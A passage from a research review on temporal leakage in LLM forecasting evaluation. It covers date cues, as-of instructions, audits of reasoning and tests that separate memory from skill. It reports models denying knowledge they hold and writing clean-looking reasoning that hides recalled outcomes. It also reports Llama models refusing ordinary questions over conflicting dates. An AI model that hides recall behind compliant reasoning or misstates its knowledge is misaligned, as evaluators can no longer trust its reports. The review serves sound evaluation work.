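| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | 33.2 | 38.5 | February 2025 | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 23.7 | 34.6 | December 2024 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2026 | 19.3 | 18.1 | November 2024 | – |
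| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 14.4 | 18.7 | September 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 38.3 | 49.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 2025 | 41.6 | 30.9 | July 2025 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 25.6 | 31.1 | June 2024 | January 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 16.7 | 24.2 | May 2024 | January 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 6.3 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | April 2024 | – |
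| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | −4.7 (n.s.) | 0.8 (n.s.) | December 2023 | December 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 5.6 (n.s.) | 7.6 (n.s.) | Not measurable | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | Not measurable | Not measurable | Not measurable | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | −9.6 (n.s.) | Not measurable | Not measurable | – |

(n.s. means that the 95% interval includes zero.)

When given a wrong date, ten of the models apply what they learned about a past crisis to unrelated data. If figures from a quiet month are labelled October 2008, for example, their answers tend to become pessimistic. In the most affected models, 86% to 100% of answers mention the year on the false label, and up to 77% mention recognisable events from that time. The true year hardly ever appears. A shift of exactly six years, which keeps the calendar month the same, still gave a transplant effect of 16.6 points, so the season doesn't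 explain the effect.

A date in the prompt should not trigger recall of events after a model's training cutoff, because the model has no memory of them. Jia tested this on months after each model's measured cutoff and found that adding the date changed the share of bearish calls by at most about 7 percentage points in either direction.

Masking the date doesn't remove the memory. When Jia showed GPT-5.5 the masked snapshots and asked it to date them, it named the right year for every month up to 2024, yet stating the date widened its gap by 21.5 points. GPT-5.5 can evidently work out the date when asked, but doesn't make full use of it when writing hypotheses. Qwen3.6-27B named the right year only 9% of the time, and stating the date widened its gap by a similar amount. For GPT-5.4-mini, the background details mattered more than the date. Stating the date added 14.4 points to the gap, and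 restoring the details added another 19.4.

### Newer models respond more to the date

All six models from 2026 have a trigger effect, as do four of the five from 2025. Only three of the four models from 2024 could be measured, and none of those three has it. Size doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, has the effect, while Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier Alibaba model of much the same design and size as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, don't.

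The evidence from 2024 is limited. Two of the three measurable models are small, and their recall of market outcomes was no better than chance, so there may have been little recall for a date to trigger. The negative result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which recalled the direction correctly for 68% of months, but the date did not affect its hypotheses.

Jia doesn't know what changed between model generations. The obvious explanation is that developers train newer models differently, but newer models also have more recent data. Of the 12 models with a measured cutoff, all those with cutoffs in May 2024 or later show the effect, and the two with earlier cutoffs don't. One extra month of text seems unlikely to make such a difference, but with so few models near the boundary, it is hard to separate the effect of training methods from that of newer data.

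Jia measures the cutoffs with a simpler query, giving the model a date and no data and asking for the outcome. The query is adapted from Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025). Jia usually repeats it 20 times for each month tested and takes as the cutoff the last month for which more than 10% of the replies include a claim to recall a direction. The 12 measured cutoffs span 22 months. Seven can be compared with a date from the developer, and five of those seven are three to eight months earlier than the developer's date.

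Jia calls these dates effective cutoffs, but the rule counts a model's claims to recall outcomes, so the dates are closer to where those claims stop. A model that denies knowing outcomes it can recall, as GPT-5 did with share prices, would get too early a date. Gemini 2.5 Pro's eight-month gap therefore doesn't prove that it learned nothing about the second half of 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5's date under this rule is October 2024, whereas the FinCutBench questions put the end of its knowledge in February 2025. Even so, the dates differ enough between models that using one test period for all of them is risky. Jia had set February 2025 as the start of the period after the cutoff, but five of the models claimed to recall outcomes from that month or later.

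The trigger effect also depends on the numerical precision of the model's weights, which developers often lower to save memory. Qwen3.6-27B had a trigger effect of 19.3 points with 8-bit weights but only 5.6 with 16-bit weights, and the 16-bit interval (−2.3 to 13.4) includes zero. Its transplant effect hardly changed, so that may be the more robust measure.

The models write hypotheses rather than probability forecasts, and Jia counts the directions of those hypotheses without scoring whether they were right or how confident the model was. A smaller check on US Treasury yields, which also counted directions, gave trigger effects of 21 to 63 points in three models, so the effect isn't limited to one market. We don't know how far the date in the Eastmere question would move a probability. The transplant results do suggest that disguising an event with a false date is risky, because a model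 told that the Eastmere vote took place in April 2020 might forecast it as a referendum held during the pandemic.

### Today's date on questions that don't depend on it

Evaluators often include today's date in the prompt without realizing it. Before a chat model reads a conversation, software called a chat template combines the messages into one text, and many templates add the current date to the system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined eleven widely used evaluation packages and found that none fixes this date by default. The same test can therefore produce different prompts on different days.

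Two papers have measured how the hidden date affects ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, where it should make no difference. Their results seem to differ on how much it matters.

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with every date in 2024 in the prompt and compared each model's best day with its worst. On multiple-choice tests the difference averaged 2.5 points. The largest was 6.1 points, for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. On GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, the average difference was 7.8 points and the largest was 14.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, tested over a single week in December 2025, varied by up to 4 points on GPQA.

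A best-to-worst range makes an effect look larger as the number of dates grows. Most of the GPQA differences in the paper are multiples of 1/198, which suggests a test of 198 questions, so 6.1 points would be 12 questions. Now suppose that the date only adds noise, and that accuracy varies between dates with a standard deviation of one point, or two questions. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected difference between best and worst depends on how many dates the evaluator tries:

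| Dates tried | Expected difference between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 15 | 3.5 points |
| 366 | 5.9 points |

Random variation of about two questions is therefore enough to produce a six-point gap between the highest and lowest scores over a leap year, even if no date is better than another. An evaluator who runs a test on one day and repeats it on another will usually see a much smaller change, because the six-point gap is between the two most extreme days of the year.

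Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' other results support the noise explanation. A model's scores on two tests move in the same direction on 51% of dates, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a date that raises one score is about as likely to lower the other. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, changing the date affected accuracy about as much as other small changes to the setup. The standard deviation was 0.78% of average accuracy across dates, compared with 0.61% when changing how many questions the computer processes at once, 0.75% when shuffling the answer options, and 0.78% when rewording the system prompt.

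Long answers and a small test may explain the larger swings in mathematics. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that a small early difference has more room to grow in a long answer, and they found that asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step made it more sensitive to the date on MMLU too. The GSM8K differences also suggest that the test had only 132 questions, in which case each question would move the score by about three quarters of a point.

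Zahran and colleagues measured how the stated date affects answers to individual questions as well as total scores. They gave six open models 96 questions from each of four tests (24 combinations) and compared nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only 2.3 points. On a 96-question test, that is about six switches, perhaps four one way and two the other. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of the questions, about as many as changing the batch size did. Rerunning a test with the same date and settings reproduced every answer exactly, so the date caused the switches.

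To see whether any date made a model worse overall, Zahran and colleagues tested whether the switches went one way more often than chance would explain. Comparing eight random dates with the baseline in all 24 combinations gives 192 tests. If the usual threshold of p < 0.05 is applied to each, several will probably pass by luck, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

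0.05 / 192 ≈ 0.00026

No loss was close to significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even without the correction, only two of the 192 comparisons had p-values below 0.05. One was a loss (p = 0.035) and the other an improvement. Zahran and colleagues also looked separately at the six dates from 2024 to 2026 that changed each combination's output most, and none caused a significant loss. With 96 questions, though, a real loss of two or three points would be easy to miss.

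The papers disagree partly because they tested different numbers of dates. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a range of 9.9 points over the year, and Zahran and colleagues found 6.2 points over 15 dates, which is about the ratio expected from the table above. For gpt-oss-20b, the ranges are 12.9 and 4.2 points, a larger gap than the number of dates explains, and the papers also used different questions and settings. Both sets of results are still consistent with the main point, that the date changes which questions a model gets right much more than how many.

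### When the date conflicts with the stated cutoff

Dates far outside 2024–2026 can lower accuracy much more. Zahran and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the dates, from any year, that most changed each model's output. With these dates, two Llama models lost up to 36.5 points of accuracy, while the other four models had no statistically significant loss. Llama-3.2-3B did worst with dates in 1941 and 1963, and Llama-3.1-8B did worst with a date in 3846.

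The models mostly lost these points by refusing to answer. Both Llama templates print a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 directly above today's date, so a model that reads "1963" gets a present 60 years before the end of its own knowledge. Some of its refusals mention the conflict. To test whether the cutoff line mattered, Zahran and colleagues changed it while leaving the damaging date in place:

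| Cutoff line for Llama-3.2-3B | Loss on MMLU, date in 1941 | Loss on instruction following, date in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (the original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| No cutoff line | 7.3 | 3.1 |

When the prompt gives a cutoff of 1900, the stated date no longer comes before the cutoff, and most of the loss disappears. But a cutoff of 3000 also reduces the loss, even though it increases the conflict between the two dates, so their order can't be the whole cause. The exact date also matters. Stating 1 July 1963 lowered the model's MMLU score by 19.8 points, while 14 July 1963 lowered it by only 5.2.

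Backtests create a milder form of this conflict whenever they give a model a current date earlier than its cutoff. An early date alone doesn't seem to cause refusals. The dates 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000 precede every tested model's cutoff, and they had effects similar to those of random dates.

### Today's date on forecasting questions

Today's date matters for the Eastmere question because the model can use it to work out whether the vote is over. Results from mathematics and science tests therefore can't settle how stating the date affects a forecast. Forecasting prompts often include a date. The prompt printed in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gives the day each question was created, and Pratt and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the date 1 August 2022. Few studies have directly tested what happens when only that date changes.

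In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave three open models the US interest rate, growth and inflation at a past date and asked them to forecast one of these figures a year later. They then repeated the prompt with the same numbers but moved the current date to February 2030 and the target to February 2031. They did this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, collecting 100 forecasts with each version. If a model relied only on the numbers and general economics, the two sets of forecasts should look alike.

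When the models were given the same economic figures with either the true date or a 2030 date, their forecasts differed significantly for all three models and all three figures, even after a Bonferroni correction. The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 were an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. With the true date, the models mostly interpreted these as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts. With the 2030 date, their responses focused more on inflation. The figures for May 2021 were fairly similar, but the true date raised the growth forecasts because the models identified the recovery from the pandemic.

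Eliseev and Seleznev also compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035, for which the models have no memorized data. Most of those differences were much smaller, with some exceptions, such as the Qwen model's growth forecasts, which varied with the month. So the forecasts seem to depend mainly on what the models learned in training about a real period, as they did in Jia's transplant test.

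A model can use a date in the prompt to recall what was already known at the time, which isn't temporal leakage. An economist in November 2008 knew that banks were failing, so a model that uses the date to supply this background is forecasting sensibly. But the date can also lead the model to use later events. In one forecast dated August 2008, the Qwen model cited a sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

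However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of the stated current date. Its fake version changes the date of the figures, the current date and the target date together, and every prompt also contains an as-of instruction. It also covers numerical forecasts, not yes-or-no probabilities. In FinDendro, the month in question stayed the same, and adding an assumed current date barely changed GPT-5's accuracy. The event's date may be a stronger cue than the current date, which would fit both results. If a question names June 2023, the model can use what it knows about that month regardless of the stated current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a year rarely makes a model change its verb tenses to match, which also suggests that the current date has a limited effect.

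A cleaner test would ask the same Eastmere question twice, with no instruction to forget anything, and change only the date given as today's, from a week before the vote to a week after. If the model had no record of the result, its probability should hardly change, and a jump towards 0 or 1 with the later date would be a sign of false recall. No published study seems to have done this with a large set of yes/no questions.

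## Asking a model to answer as of an earlier date

Newer models leave evaluators with fewer fair questions, because a fair question must be about events after the model's training cutoff. Claude Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, so an evaluator who tests it in October 2026 has at most five months of events to ask about. Comparing several models is harder still, because every question must come after the latest cutoff among them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and therefore the fewest usable questions.

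An as-of instruction tells the model to answer as if it were an earlier date, or as if it knew nothing after that date. For the Eastmere vote, it might be "Use only information available before 1 November 2025." If Claude Opus 5 could do that, it could be tested on the vote even though its training data cover it, and evaluators could end the shortage by turning decades of elections, wars and company results into forecasting questions. There is reason to doubt that it can. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found that a declared date hardly changed GPT-5's accuracy, and Jia found that a date can itself trigger recall.

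### What models manage to set aside

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of knowledge in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. In their main prompt, they tell the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned of later developments, "even if they seem obvious or intuitive to you now". The success rates are averages for DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o.

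| Kind of knowledge | Example | Answer that fits the earlier date | Questions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct facts | The US president, as of 2022 | Joe Biden, not Donald Trump | 675 | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | "TikTok", as of about 2010 | The sound of a clock, not the video app | 303 | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | The year of the Tokyo Olympics, as of 2018 | 2020, not 2021 | 689 | 19.2% |

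The Olympics question is difficult because it doesn't mention the pandemic that delayed the Games, yet the model has to leave out the pandemic and everything that followed from it. Forecasting questions are usually difficult for the same reason. To forecast the Eastmere vote as of November 2025, a model would have to set aside the result, the construction contracts, the street closures and any later article that takes the tram for granted.

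The success rates depend on how Gao and colleagues define success. Questions about facts and consequences have two options, and the model succeeds if it switches from its usual answer to the other one. Random guessing would succeed half the time, so a rate of 19.2% means the models mostly kept their usual answers. For word meanings, software compares the model's definition with the old and new meanings and counts any movement towards the old one as a success. A reworded modern definition could pass by luck, so the 70% success rate probably overstates how often the models returned to the old meaning.

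Models trained to reason at length did much better on questions about consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% of them and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues conclude that the task depends on causal reasoning. But a model could pass the test without forgetting anything, by remembering the pandemic and reversing its effect to reach "2020". This is harder with a probability, because a model that remembers Eastmere's approval can't easily work out whether it would otherwise have given 0.6 or 0.8.

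### Better ways to phrase the instruction

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) reused Gao and colleagues' main prompt and questions, but tried to improve the results by having the model write a sentence or two before its answer. In one version, the model restates the limit on its knowledge. In another, it summarises the relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. Asking for both generally worked best. The table shows how often each model chose the correct option out of four on the questions about consequences.

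| Model | Basic prompt | Reason step by step | Restate the limit | Restate the limit, then recall facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

The combined prompt adds 9 to 20 points on consequences. On direct facts, it adds 12 points for Llama and 10 for GPT-4o but lowers gpt-oss-120b's score by 2. On word meanings, the gains are 4 points or less. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning halves GPT-4o's score on consequences. Asai and colleagues suspect that this reasoning leads the model to bring up related facts from after the cutoff.

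These gains are much smaller than the difference between the two papers' results. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o gave up its usual answer on 14% of the consequence questions in Gao and colleagues' tests and 57% in Asai and colleagues' tests. The later study offered four options instead of two, so a random choice would avoid the usual answer three times in four. It also dropped questions that any of its models got wrong without a cutoff. A success rate from one setup is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another.

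Asai and colleagues also built a test from 900 historical events, from the 13th century to the 21st. They asked whether an event with a given name had ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before the event. The combined prompt raised Llama's success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer was always "No", so a prompt that merely made the model more likely to answer "No" would also raise the score. Including events from before the cutoff would have revealed such a bias.

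Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested simpler changes to the wording in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*. They asked models to answer as of an earlier date, and counted it as a leak when a model gave the exact date of an unexpected event that happened later. "Use only information available before" the earlier date led to fewer leaks than "Assume today is" that date, and both instructions worked better before the question than after it.

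| Model | As-of date 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

Ding and colleagues take the high one-day rates as a sign that models handle nearby dates badly. Guessing may also contribute, since a model asked for an event's date while treating the day before it as today can do well by answering "tomorrow". Guessing can't explain why Gemini still names the exact day about 40% of the time when the event is a month away.

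A model with a low leakage rate can also make useless forecasts. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked older models for share prices a year after the as-of date. They counted a leak when the model could recall the real price and its forecast missed that price by less than 3% of the price on the as-of date. Explicitly telling the models not to use later information cut GPT-4o's leakage from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between its forecasts and human analysts' forecasts grew from $72 to $491. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts stayed much closer to the analysts' ($84 away), but its leakage fell only to 44%.

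### Comparing instructed ignorance with the real thing

In a forecasting test, a model asked to answer as of an earlier date has to give a probability about as good as one from a model that never learned the outcome, so a changed answer is not enough. Li, Wang and colleagues tried to check this using questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events. Their paper gives the number of yes/no questions as 477 in the abstract and 470 in the description of the data. About 201 resolved before the earliest of the nine models' stated cutoffs, and up to 276 resolved after the latest.

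Each model answered under four prompts, which combined two choices. The prompt either did or didn't limit the model to knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and the model either answered directly or reasoned first. Li, Wang and colleagues ran every prompt three times and averaged the probabilities. With the instruction in place, they call the older questions "simulated ignorance" and the newer ones "true ignorance", and measure

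gap = average Brier score on newer questions − average Brier score on older questions

The gap would be about zero if the two sets were equally hard and the instruction made the models behave as though they had never learned the outcomes. A positive gap means the models still do better on questions whose answers they may have learned in training.

Without the instruction, all nine models scored much better on the older questions than on the newer ones. Adding the instruction reduced that difference by 48%.

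The instruction worked far better on some subjects than on others. It closed 91% of the gap between older and newer questions in business, leaving 0.010, but only 33% in geopolitics, leaving 0.111. These figures imply that the advantage on older questions before the instruction was about 0.11 in business and 0.17 in geopolitics. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that elections and wars get so much coverage that the instruction cannot suppress what models learned about them. That is plausible, but each of the six subjects may have only about 33 older and 46 newer questions. If the Brier scores of single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the gap for one subject has a standard error of about 0.06, so chance could account for much of the contrast.

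The three models that Li, Wang and colleagues class as reasoning models had larger gaps than the other six:

| | Gap when answering directly | Gap when reasoning first | Reasoning with no later facts | Reasoning without logical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% | 96.7% |

Asking for reasoning narrowed the difference between older and newer questions when there was no as-of instruction, but slightly widened the gap in both groups when there was one. Li, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to audit the written reasoning on older questions, and the last two columns show the results. On a sample of 36 traces, GPT-4o agreed with human judges 94% of the time on each measure.

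Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gap to how developers train reasoning models. They argue that because reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and reasoning that follows instructions, it teaches a model to write compliant reasoning that leads to the answer it remembers. This is conjecture, because they didn't compare any model before and after such training. The gap may instead exist because the reasoning models remember more outcomes. The grouping is also doubtful, since OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models as reasoning models but the paper counts them among the other six.

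### How much of the gap is memory?

The older questions might just have been easier. Li, Wang and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against this.

One study compared GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fall after GPT-5.1's stated cutoff of September 2024 but before DeepSeek's. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.204 and DeepSeek 0.136 (lower is better). On questions after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek 0.23, so DeepSeek isn't the better forecaster in general. When the scores are plotted by quarter, GPT-5.1's worsens by about 0.13 at September 2024 and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at January 2025, whereas a change in the difficulty of the questions should have affected both models at the same time. The older and newer questions were also about equally hard for Metaculus users, whose forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored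 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one.

The comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek is the most persuasive of these because the questions are identical, but it depends on the cutoffs being right. The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. If the earlier date is right, some of the quarter's questions fall at or after the cutoff. Both dates are stated cutoffs, and nobody tested whether DeepSeek knew the outcomes. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, DeepSeek's recall of financial facts ended in the same quarter as GPT-5's, although its knowledge of news may extend further. Late-2024 questions also fall between the earliest and latest cutoffs of the nine models, so the first paper's own rule for dividing the questions should have excluded them.

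The human baseline has a different problem. The paper sets it beside average model scores of 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones, a gap of 0.13. The gaps reported under the instruction are much smaller, and for direct answers they average

(3 × 0.086 + 6 × 0.064) / 9 ≈ 0.07

The 0.11 figure therefore probably comes from runs without the instruction. With the instruction, the models' average on the older questions would be about 0.17, which roughly matches the result of closing 48% of the difference. That leaves a gap of 0.07, still more than six times the human gap of 0.011, so the correction makes the comparison weaker, but it still holds.

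The fixed as-of date adds a difficulty that the human forecasts don't measure. People made those forecasts soon after each question opened, but the instruction told every model to answer as of 1 January 2023. The older questions were at most about 15 months ahead of that date, and the newer ones at least two years. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would probably do worse on more distant events, so its accuracy would differ between older and newer questions even if it used no knowledge of the outcomes.

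Models can also do better on older questions without recalling the outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. Four still did better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 relative to the crowd's forecasts. They attribute this to recency, meaning that a model knows more about the background to events soon after its cutoff. The 0.061 figure is close to the gap of 0.064 for the six other models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, though the two measures differ.

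Recency could also have helped DeepSeek on the late-2024 questions, since its training data presumably include more of that autumn's news. But a model told to answer as of January 2023 shouldn't use that news either, so DeepSeek's advantage is evidence that the instruction failed, whether the model remembered the outcomes or only the events leading up to them. An evaluator still can't use the 52% to correct a score, because it combines the effects of remembered outcomes, later background knowledge and the longer distance to the newer events.

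### Why clean reasoning proves so little

An evaluator can sometimes catch the remaining leaks by reading what the model writes before it answers. In one of Asai and colleagues' examples, a model given a cutoff at the end of 2020 is asked whether Bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador. It writes that the country's legislature passed the law on 9 June 2021, then that it has no information after 2020, and answers "No". The benchmark counts this as a success, although the text before the answer shows the leak.

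A different prompt produces the reasoning that nothing public in 2020 indicated that El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin, "but plans were discussed". This could easily pass an audit for later facts because it mentions no date after the cutoff, but the remark about plans may come from knowledge of the later law. Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts can't guarantee true forgetting.

Hidden recall can influence which precedents the model picks, how much weight it gives them and its final probability. Suppose a model would give Eastmere's tram line a 0.7 probability of approval without hindsight, but a vague memory of the approval pulls its forecast halfway to 1. It answers 0.85, and the same paragraph about costs and earlier referendums could justify either number. The Brier score falls from (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225, so moving halfway to the correct answer gives three quarters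 of the improvement that knowing it outright would give. Zhang and Stadie derive this as a general rule for memories that pull a forecast towards the truth.

In one of Li, Wang and colleagues' case studies, a Gemini model had to estimate the chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare and suggested a starting point of 10–20%, then answered 4%. Its response doesn't show whether it went lower because it remembered that the war went on or because it had other good reasons.

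Other cases in the paper are less suitable as examples of hidden memory. When a Gemini model gave a probability of 1 that a new country would join NATO in 2023, it listed parliamentary ratifications in its reasoning, so the violation was visible. A ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon had happened by 1 January 2025, within Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated cutoff of January 2025, and the model cited a November 2024 report in its reasoning. The paper nevertheless presents the model's forecast about the ceasefire as one made without knowledge of the outcome.

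The audit figures show how little a clean trace can tell an evaluator. Among the reasoning models, 98.8% of traces on older questions contained no later facts. Suppose that the models remembered the outcomes of half those questions and that every violation came from that half. Then 97.6% of the traces written with a memory of the outcome were still clean. Even if a model without such a memory always wrote a clean trace, finding one would multiply the odds of a genuine forecast by only

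1 / 0.976 ≈ 1.02

An evaluator who started at 50% would end up at about 51%.

Removing later facts from the explanation doesn't change the score much either. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each model's explanation into single claims, searched for the earliest date anyone could have known each claim, and estimated how much each contributed to the prediction. They used 1,942 questions from before the models' cutoffs, first with only a date instruction and then also asking the model to review its own answer.

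| Model | Weight of leaked claims, before → after review | Brier score, before → after review |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% → 1.6% | 0.195 → 0.201 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% → 1.7% | 0.132 → 0.132 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% → 0.8% | 0.161 → 0.160 |

For Qwen, the review removed more than two thirds of the visible leakage but barely changed the score. The leaked claims may have contributed little to Qwen's accuracy, or the memory behind them may have kept influencing the probability after the review removed them. The method can't distinguish these explanations because it can only give weight to claims that the model writes down.

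Records of what a model looks up are also hard to interpret. In *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, Ye (2026) had models predict which of two companies would have higher revenue growth, using only filings from before a set date. Without the filings, a DeepSeek model could recall the companies' later revenue in 84% of tests, yet it picked the right company in only 29 of 48 tasks and did no better with real names than with disguised ones. Remembering a related figure evidently doesn't always lead to the right answer. When Ye put one company's true future revenue in the prompt, the model's final answers shifted towards that company, but any change in its searches was too small to distinguish from chance.

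## Statistical tests that separate recall from forecasting

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that if the wording of a model's answers doesn't reveal hidden recall, its scores can't reveal it either. They call a model's forecasting ability "non-identified" when the outcome was in its training data, meaning that no number of the model's answers is enough to determine that ability.

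The evaluator wants the forecast a model would have made if trained only on text from before the as-of date. That model doesn't exist, so the evaluator uses one that was also trained on later text. Suppose it correctly forecasts that Eastmere's voters will approve the tram line. It may have followed the as-of instruction and reasoned well, or ignored the instruction and recalled the result. A wrong answer is equally ambiguous, because it may be a genuine forecasting error or an imitation of what people were predicting at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that any answer from the model trained on later text is compatible with every possible answer from the model trained only on earlier text. Fine-tuning a model to forget doesn't help, because the model may only have learned to suppress the information.

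In one test, GPT-4o was told to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time. The 40% probably comes from only about five quarters, since the data end in February 2025. But no economist forecasts growth with 98% accuracy, so the 98% is strong evidence of recall even without the comparison to quarters after the training cutoff.

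That inference depends on a limit to how accurate an honest forecast could be, which the proof leaves out. Elections have no such obvious limit, so a model that gets 80% of them right could be skilled or could remember some results. The tests in this section all need outside information or an extra assumption to distinguish skill from memory.

A direct recall test can show that a model has memorized data, but can't rule it out. When asked to recall unemployment rates, GPT-4o was off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for dates before its cutoff and 0.26 for dates after it. If it had failed that test, a differently worded question might still have brought out the figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also warn against using a few newer questions as a check on many older ones. If a model is right on 70% of 300 older questions and 60% of 30 newer ones, the standard error of the difference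 is about 9 points, so the evaluator can't tell the 10-point gap from chance.

### Degrees of recall

Suppose an evaluator asks for a forecast of the Eastmere vote as of 1 November 2025. A model trained on the official count has exact recall. A second model's training data end on 5 December, two days before the vote, but include a late-November poll with 80% in favour. This model has partial recall, because the poll is early evidence of the outcome that nobody had on 1 November. A third model's data end in October, and its forecast is ordinary inference from the trend that towns usually approve such lines.

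Zhang and Stadie put all three on one scale. If H is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome (1 or 0) and w is how far memory pulls the forecast towards the outcome, the model's answer is

P = (1 − w) × H + w × Y

Exact recall has w = 1 and an honest forecast has w = 0. Values in between indicate partial recall, and no natural threshold separates inference from memory. A poll might move the forecast slightly toward the result, and a count of half the ballots might move it most of the way there. The as-of date also matters, because the late-November poll would be fair evidence for a forecast made on 1 December. Leaked information may affect the trend too. If several towns approved tram lines in 2026, a model that read about them may have a higher estimate of how often towns do so, without remembering anything about Eastmere.

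An answer of 0.92 could therefore come from a genuine forecast of 0.92 with w = 0, 0.6 with w = 0.8, or 0.2 with w = 0.9.

### Asking what the model remembers

In the June 2026 version of *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan use a separate prompt, the date-only query, to test what the model remembers. They give it a company's name, ticker symbol and a trading day, but no news to reason from, and ask whether the share price rose or fell. The model must reply "up", "down" or "unknown".

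They then read the probability that the model gives each word before it produces one. Lookahead Propensity (LAP) is the probability that it commits to a direction:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318% on 29 July. Given only the company's name, its ticker and that second date, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up", so the lookahead propensity (LAP) is almost 1.

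The forecast comes from another prompt. It shows the model a headline and asks whether the news is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Gao, Jiang and Yan fit the regression

next-day return = a × forecast + b × LAP + c × (forecast × LAP) + company effect + date effect + error

In this equation, a forecast one step higher goes with a return that is a + c × LAP higher. If c is positive, the forecasts are more informative about returns on days for which the model's outputs indicate recall. Gao, Jiang and Yan take this as evidence that the forecasts draw partly on memory. The test shows the direction of the effect but not how much of the forecast comes from memory.

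They ran the test with Llama 3.3 on both share prices and companies' capital expenditure (spending on assets such as buildings and equipment). In the table, t is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

| | Share prices | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | Bloomberg headlines, 2012–2023 | Openings of earnings calls, 2006–2020 |
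| What it forecasts | Next-day return | Spending two quarters later, as a share of assets |
| Observations | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Effect of one forecast step, without LAP in the regression | 0.21 points | 0.547 points |
| Interaction c | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | 0.512 (t = 2.01) |
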